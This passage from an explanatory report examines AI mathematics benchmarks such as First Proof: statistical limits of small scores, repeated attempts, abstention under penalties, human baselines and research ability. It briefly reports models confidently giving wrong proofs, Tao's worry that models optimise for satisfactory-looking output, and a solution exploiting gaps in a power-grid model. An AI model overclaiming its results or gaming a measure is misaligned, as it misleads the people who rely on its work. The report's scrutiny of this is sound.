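| ProofCouncil in October: 9 of 10 | 60–98% |

A score of zero also leaves room for some ability. A system that solves 26% of such problems has a 5% chance of failing ten in a row, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. After 0 of 10, Humanize's result in October, the one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 26%. For n failures in a row, the limit is

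1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives a limit of 78% after two failures, the number of questions in Kirgis and colleagues' main test, and 18% after 15 failures, the number of projects each agent failed in Lee and colleagues' test. For the four models that solved none of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures, the limit is about 4%. These limits apply to the systems as tested, with the same budget and grading.

The calculations account only for random sampling error, but First Proof didn't choose its problems at random. Abouzaid and colleagues chose the June problems for balance across fields, places, difficulty and novelty. A mathematician whose questions all come from one field could see a solve rate outside the interval.

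### Comparing two scores

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly in October, up from seven of ten in June if we count the one it lost to server errors. Fisher's exact test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the 16 successes and four failures were dealt at random into two sets of ten, the sets would differ by at least two successes 58% of the time, so p is about 0.58. With ProofCouncil's official June score of six, p is still 0.30.

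ProofCouncil may have improved, but the two scores aren't enough to show it. If the true solve rate rose from 70% to 90%, a test would need about 60 problems in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A comparison is stronger when both systems try the same problems, because neither can get an easier set. Suppose one system solves 60 of 100 problems, and another solves those 60 and ten more. If the systems had tried separate sets of 100, scores of 60 and 70 could easily differ by chance (p ≈ 0.14). On the same set, the results differ only on the ten extra problems. If a coin flip decided which system solved each of those ten, the same system would solve all ten only once in 512 times.

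Ten problems are still very few for comparing two systems. In October, ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra both solved six, ProofCouncil alone solved three and Astra alone solved one. If the systems were equally good, the four problems that only one of them solved would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time, so the batch doesn't show which system is better. Even the June result, six passes for ProofCouncil and one for Momus, falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Their results differed on five problems, and with equally good systems all five would favor the same one 6% of the time. To reach the threshold in a set of ten, one system has to solve at least six problems that the other fails.

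Running the same problems again doesn't solve this. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, warns against counting repeated runs of one task as separate comparisons. If three runs of the October test all gave the same result, counting them separately would turn three wins to one into nine to three and lower the p-value from 0.625 to 0.15, even though the comparison would still rest on the same four problems.

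*From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. OpenAI's public models solved five problems in June and seven in October. Combining these results into 12 out of 20 gives a narrower interval of 39–78%, but it treats two models as one system and assumes that the batches were equally hard and graded alike.

Pooling easy and hard problems can even reverse a comparison. Suppose system X solves 80% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while Y solves 70% and 20%. If X tries 10 easy problems and 30 hard ones, it solves 17 of 40. If Y tries 30 easy problems and 10 hard ones, it solves 23 of 40 and appears better, although X is better at both kinds. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a related problem, where averaging over two ways of running a test can hide that the winner depends on which one is used.

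### Many attempts at one problem

At least one system solved each of the ten October problems, but no single system solved them all. Counting a problem as solved when anyone succeeds is like giving one system several tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that solves a problem on 20% of tries has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. If it succeeds on only 1% of tries, that chance falls to 10%, but it rises to 72% with 128 tries. A company that reports one success without the number of attempts may therefore have a system that almost always fails.

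The formula overstates the benefit of repeated tries when the system fails on the same problems every time. A system that solves the same fifth of the problems on every try and never solves the others also has an average solve rate of 20%, but after ten tries it has still solved only 20% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra's record on the Erdős conjectures is closer to this pattern. It solved two of them on every attempt and never solved most of the rest.

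Extra attempts also help only if the user can tell which answer is right. Ten attempts at p = 0.2 produce two right answers and eight wrong ones on average, so a user who picks one at random is still right only 20% of the time. A Lean checker can find the correct proofs with little effort if the system can write them in Lean, but someone has to read ordinary proofs. Thirty specialists needed two days to check the 39 answers in June, and with ten attempts at every problem they would have had up to 400 to check.

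A model can take over some of this work, but it needs a lot of computation. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a proof search for olympiad problems in which a model first writes 128 proofs and then checks each distinct one 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks are usable and every usable check gives it full marks. The first round can take up to 8,192 checks, and the search can continue for seven more rounds. Because the same model writes and checks the proofs, it may make the same mistake in all 64 checks.

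### When it pays to abstain

In June, a wrong proof cost a system nothing, so its best policy was always to answer. October's negative marks changed this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c and no answer scores 0. If a system's answer is right with probability p, its average score for answering is

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1/4, a system should answer when it is more than 20% likely to be right. With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%. A mathematician could set c by comparing the time a wrong proof wastes with the time a right one saves. If a right proof saves one day of work and a wrong one wastes three, c is 3, and only answers with more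 than a 75% chance of being right are worth reading.

Scores in October ran from −1 to 1, which suggests a threshold of about 50%, although referees could give marks in between. An answer labelled as partial got zero for correctness, the same as no answer.

To follow this rule, a system has to estimate how likely it is to be right. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in First Proof's own February trials, models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems and only two held up. This slightly overstates the models' confidence, since ChatGPT's output on the light sets problem stated that it had no answer. Still, with a penalty of 1, a system with two right answers and eight wrong ones would score −6, which is worse than leaving all ten blank.

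Siege was right on three of the five problems it answered in October. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, that gives a score of +1, whereas four right answers and six wrong ones would give −2. But three out of five is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 23% to 88%, so we can't tell whether Siege's answers are right more than half the time.

We also don't know what Siege would have answered on the other five. Abstaining lowered its score by three points if four of those answers would have been right, but raised it by three if only one would have been. An examiner could find out by asking for the withheld answers afterwards and grading them separately. Developers can make a harness more or less cautious, so the number of abstentions partly reflects their choice.

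The test would be more informative if the system had to give a probability with each answer. If it gives some answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of those answers should be right. Checking this would take far more than ten problems.

### Why people did not score ten out of ten

Every First Proof problem has a human proof because contributors could submit only problems they had solved, so the proofs don't amount to a human score of ten out of ten. A mathematician who solves one in five of the questions they try, and submits only the successes, would appear to solve 100%. Likewise, people would appear to score zero on a set of ten problems chosen because only GPT-6 Astra had solved them.

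Nature reported in June that the models fell short of top mathematicians at solving problems. That may be true in comparison with the specialists who wrote each problem, but they worked in their own fields and took from a few hours to several months. The models had 24 hours for ten problems in ten fields. Probably no single mathematician could have solved six of them in that time.

In a fair comparison, mathematicians who had not seen the proofs would get the same problem statements and access to the literature as the AI systems, with a fixed time limit. They could abstain, and referees would grade the answers without knowing which came from people. Several mathematicians, including some from neighbouring fields, would have to try each problem, because a specialist may already know the right trick. With three people per problem and two weeks each, ten problems would take 60 weeks of expert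 work.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for problems like First Proof's. The contributors' estimates of difficulty are a poor substitute. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński needed several days for problem 1 in June, but a referee thought that an expert who knew certain papers well could solve it in a few hours. The contributors of problem 10 expected a strong graduate student in their subfield to take two or three weeks, but no student tried it under test conditions.

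ARC Prize did measure how people performed, and found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in its games. On research questions, the closest to a measured human baseline is Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with 28 researchers. But only the agents could see their scores and try again, so this comparison doesn't meet the conditions above either.

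### Partial progress

A count of solved problems leaves out partial results, such as a useful lemma or a special case. In June, ProofCouncil's answer on maps between boxes contained some of the ideas in Larry Guth's proof, though not the most novel one. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, but gave no reason to think the inequality was true or any easier to prove. The referees were right to fail it as a solution, but a mathematician starting on the problem might still have found the first half of the answer useful.

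Some partial results can be measured by how much of a known gap they close. A thrackle is a drawing of a graph in which every two edges meet exactly once, either at a shared end or at a crossing. John Conway conjectured that a thrackle never has more edges than vertices. Earlier work had shown that the number of edges is at most about 1.385 times the number of vertices, and the UCLA team says Ansatz has lowered this factor to 29/22, or about 1.318. If the proof is right, it closes about a sixth of the gap between the earlier bound and 1. So far the team reports only a review by AI models, not a Lean proof.

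Special cases are harder to score. The graceful tree conjecture says that the vertices of any tree with n vertices can be numbered from 0 to n − 1 so that no two edges have the same difference between the numbers they connect. People had proved it for trees with at most four leaves, and Ansatz claims a proof for up to seven. This is progress, but infinitely many cases remain, so a percentage score wouldn't make sense.

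Counting lemmas is no better, because it can give a system its highest score on a problem it didn't fully solve. On June's ten problems, Ansatz's verifier accepted 5,013 lemmas, and 4,102 of them were for the weighted coin problem, the only one Ansatz didn't fully solve.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) grades partial progress on open problems without reference solutions, using categories that include "solved", "breakthrough" and "nontrivial". Its graders judged that Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 often made substantive progress without solving the whole problem, so a ranking that rewards such progress can differ from one that counts only solutions. Examiners can partly avoid this problem by reporting full solutions and partial progress separately, with a sentence on what each partial answer proved. This also keeps a partial answer to the coin problem from counting as a full solution.

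### How quickly a failure goes out of date

Unlike a correct proof, a failure can become outdated, because it describes only one system on one date. The models in First Proof's April trials failed on all ten June problems, but about a month later ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of them. The April failures therefore did not show that the problems were beyond AI. The trials' short time limit and weaker models may explain part of the difference.

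Other failures last longer. Agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at open-ended machine-learning research in the summer, and newer agents still failed all 15 of Lee and colleagues' projects in October. The two studies used different projects and Lee and colleagues' grading was strict, so this is only rough evidence that agents were still weak at this kind of research.

The best way to update a negative result is to give the same problem to a newer system that can't have seen a published solution. The January 2027 batch will use new problems, so it can show how well newer systems do, but not whether they can solve the problems that earlier systems failed.

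## What solving a set problem shows about research ability

A system that solved all ten First Proof problems would still have done only the last part of a mathematician's job. Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into three stages. Researchers choose the questions, which shapes where the field goes next, then develop the definitions and theories they need to approach those questions, and finally find and prove the answers. The problems begin at the third stage, after a mathematician has finished the first two.

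### The stages a test can reach

Abouzaid and colleagues think that most of the important parts of modern research come before the proof. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman answered in the early 2000s. Before he could, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new way to describe how such objects change. A test that supplied the conjecture along with Thurston's and Hamilton's work would measure only Perelman's part.

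In February, the organisers said it was essential to test the earlier stages too. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues admitted that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. One difficulty is that referees can judge a short proof in two days, but judging a definition can take years because its value becomes clear through the work other people build on it.

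Research also involves work after a proof is found. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and expands it to five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually making it part of the standard theory that students learn.

| Stage | What the tests measure |
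|---|---|
| Choosing questions | not in First Proof; a few studies of research ideas cover part of it |
| Developing definitions and theories | First Proof had no concrete proposal in June |
| Finding a proof | the main subject of the mathematical tests |
| Verifying it | referees or Lean do this as part of the grading |
| Explaining it | First Proof has scored it separately since October |
| Acceptance by other mathematicians | takes longer than any of the tests |
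| Becoming part of the standard theory | takes longer still |

AI systems can now do some of the verification. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September that Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. A similar earlier project, on the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years.

### The case for problem-solving as a guide

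Mathematicians have long treated solved problems as a sign of overall progress, and Tao explains why this used to work. Someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique along the way. Other researchers adopted it, students learned it and textbooks included it, so solving problems also advanced mathematicians' other goals.

The best evidence that this view applies to AI systems is that some of their solutions contain new ideas. For three of June's problems, they found arguments different from the human ones. Roman Sauer, whose technique appeared in two of OpenAI's October solutions, called those solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts. He concluded that mathematicians can't retreat to whatever they currently regard as the human part of their subject. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved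 entire research programmes". If he is right, the gap between proving a lemma and doing research is narrower than First Proof's three stages suggest, although people had set up those programmes.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) says he asks models to find references, write code, suggest approaches and prove things. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. He has also finally started on years of notes about ideas that had looked interesting "for later". A system that only solves the problems it is given can therefore still affect which questions a researcher pursues, because it makes old ones easier to try. When an argument looks promising, Idrissi still asks two or three other models to find faults in it and then reads it critically himself.

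### What the problem setter has already done

Abouzaid and colleagues say that identifying a lemma as a crucial step in a larger work takes significant effort. Somebody also has to decide that the lemma is worth proving and state it precisely.

Kolda regards this judgment as the mathematician's main role, even if AI systems stop inventing results and omitting citations. Much of her own work is turning a client's vague problem into a mathematical question. She argues that a good collaborator may object that it is the wrong question, whereas an AI system has no opinion on whether the question makes sense. The claim about AI systems now looks too strong, because models that refuted conjectures in Jenne and colleagues' random sample often suggested how to repair the statement, which is a small part of posing a better question.

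Another reason for caution is that in June the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published ones, as with the Möbius bands. Since February, when one mathematician told Scientific American that correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", the best systems have solved major problems with modern tools, and that description of them is no longer fair. But Sauer's example also involves an existing technique used in an unexpected place, and it doesn't show that a system could develop a theory as new as Thurston's.

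A correct proof may also leave people without an explanation. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in May that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding. At the same meeting, Tao proposed judging a proof by whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions". His August essay argues that authors shouldn't publish a result, even with a formal proof, if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

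On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. According to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), the solution is about 250,000 pages long. At 20 pages a day, one person would need 34 years to read it.

Better writing would help, but Tao warns that a proof can also be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of struggle at the hard steps, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, so readers can see where to slow down. Jean Bourgain's papers frustrated Tao as a young man, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

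### Tao's October lecture

On 9 October, three days after OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, Tao gave a lecture at Caltech called *Math 2.0*. According to the Indian Express, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimising for it is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape but are not destinations in themselves. What mathematicians learn from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution. If an AI system reaches the solution too quickly, mathematicians may never explore other approaches.

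Tao's essay connects this danger to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, because models optimise for output that looks satisfactory and companies profit from achievements they can advertise. So solving a problem may no longer be good evidence of understanding it when people use solved problems to judge AI systems.

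Many mathematicians share his concern. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) posted a declaration whose first 25 signatories all hold the Fields Medal. The signatories grant that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but they object to how companies use open problems as benchmarks. They say this could close lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed by October, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

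András Juhász of Oxford disagrees with part of this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He shares mathematicians' fears for their jobs, but thinks recent statements often confuse those fears with this aim.

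The disagreement depends largely on whether people can learn as much from a finished solution as from searching for it themselves. The early evidence is mixed. Mathematicians quickly built on OpenAI's unit distance proof but have learned very little from its Navier–Stokes paper. First Proof largely avoids the problem because people have already explored each question before a system sees it.

### Testing ideas by carrying them out

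A few researchers have tried to test an earlier stage of research, coming up with an idea worth pursuing. In one large blind study, experts compared human research ideas with those of an AI agent, which had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Judges in such studies have sometimes rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but a novel idea may not work.

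*The Ideation–Execution Gap* checked whether the ideas led to good research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either an expert or a language model. The researchers carried out the projects, and the study compared review scores for the same ideas before and after. Random assignment matters here because researchers who could choose might have picked the ideas they already believed in. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores:

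| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers who read only the proposals expected the AI ideas to be more effective, giving them an average score of 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. This difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were more effective. It does show that when reviewers had to guess from a proposal whether a method would work, they were much too optimistic about the AI ideas but nearly right, on average, about the human ones.

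The study is from June 2025, and newer models may propose better ideas. In an unequal comparison by Chen and colleagues in 2026, the agents' best methods beat those of human researchers, but people had chosen the problems and the measure of success.

Rating ideas one at a time can also miss a weakness in the ideas as a group. A model might suggest a good project to one researcher and nearly the same project to a thousand others. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in published papers. It also cites research in which AI-written reviews focused on technical validity and discussed novelty less than expert reviews did. A model may therefore be a poor judge of whether a question is worth asking.

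These studies don't test mathematical conjectures, which a system can also produce in large numbers without anyone knowing which ones matter. The need for such a test is growing. On 11 October, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance that plans to develop specialised models for tasks such as generating conjectures.

### Fields without proofs

Outside mathematics, a correct idea can look worse than its rival for a long time. In the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's circular orbits around the sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. An examiner who scored the two theories by the accuracy of their predictions would have given Ptolemy's the higher score.

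Scoring ideas by their appeal would have been no safer. Kepler noticed that there were five gaps between the six known planets and exactly five Platonic solids, the most regular solids with flat faces. He proposed that the solids fitted between the planets' spheres, a theory he thought was beautiful but which was wrong.

In the same interview, Tao said that AI had reduced the effort of generating ideas to almost zero, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. People can now generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, and the hard part is finding out which are right. A mathematician can often do this with a proof, but a biologist may need years of experiments.

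In *Grant Sanderson*, a July interview, Patel expects mathematics to show what AI progress in other fields will look like. It may, but the gap between results in mathematics and in other fields is currently large. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems and none of Lee and colleagues' 15 scientific projects. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the scores are a good reason not to assume that a system that scores well in mathematics can do research in physics or machine learning.

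Tao is also more worried about mistakes outside mathematics. His examples, in a talk on 16 October reported in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, were power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design. An AI solution could be correct within a mathematical model of a power grid but fail to meet people's real needs, or it could exploit a gap in the model. Formal proof limits the risk in pure mathematics, but it can't show that a model matches the world.

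### From hours to months

First Proof gives its systems 24 hours. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times, and Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs six days for a machine-learning project. None of these examples directly measures whether a system could run a research project by itself for months.

The short times are partly a sign of strength. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed less than a day for a problem that had taken two mathematicians four to five months, so a system may not have to work for months to do months of human work. But a long project also requires many decisions about what to do next. Suppose that a theorem depends on 20 lemmas and that a system proves each with a probability of 90%, which was ProofCouncil's solve rate in October. If the results are independent, the chance that it proves all 20 is

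0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A mathematician might not prove all 20 lemmas either. They might find that one is false, then change a definition or settle for a weaker theorem and carry on. Over several months, a system's ability to handle such setbacks may matter more than its solve rate on separate lemmas. First Proof doesn't measure this ability because failing one problem has no effect on the next. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study chose poor new directions when their first hypotheses failed.
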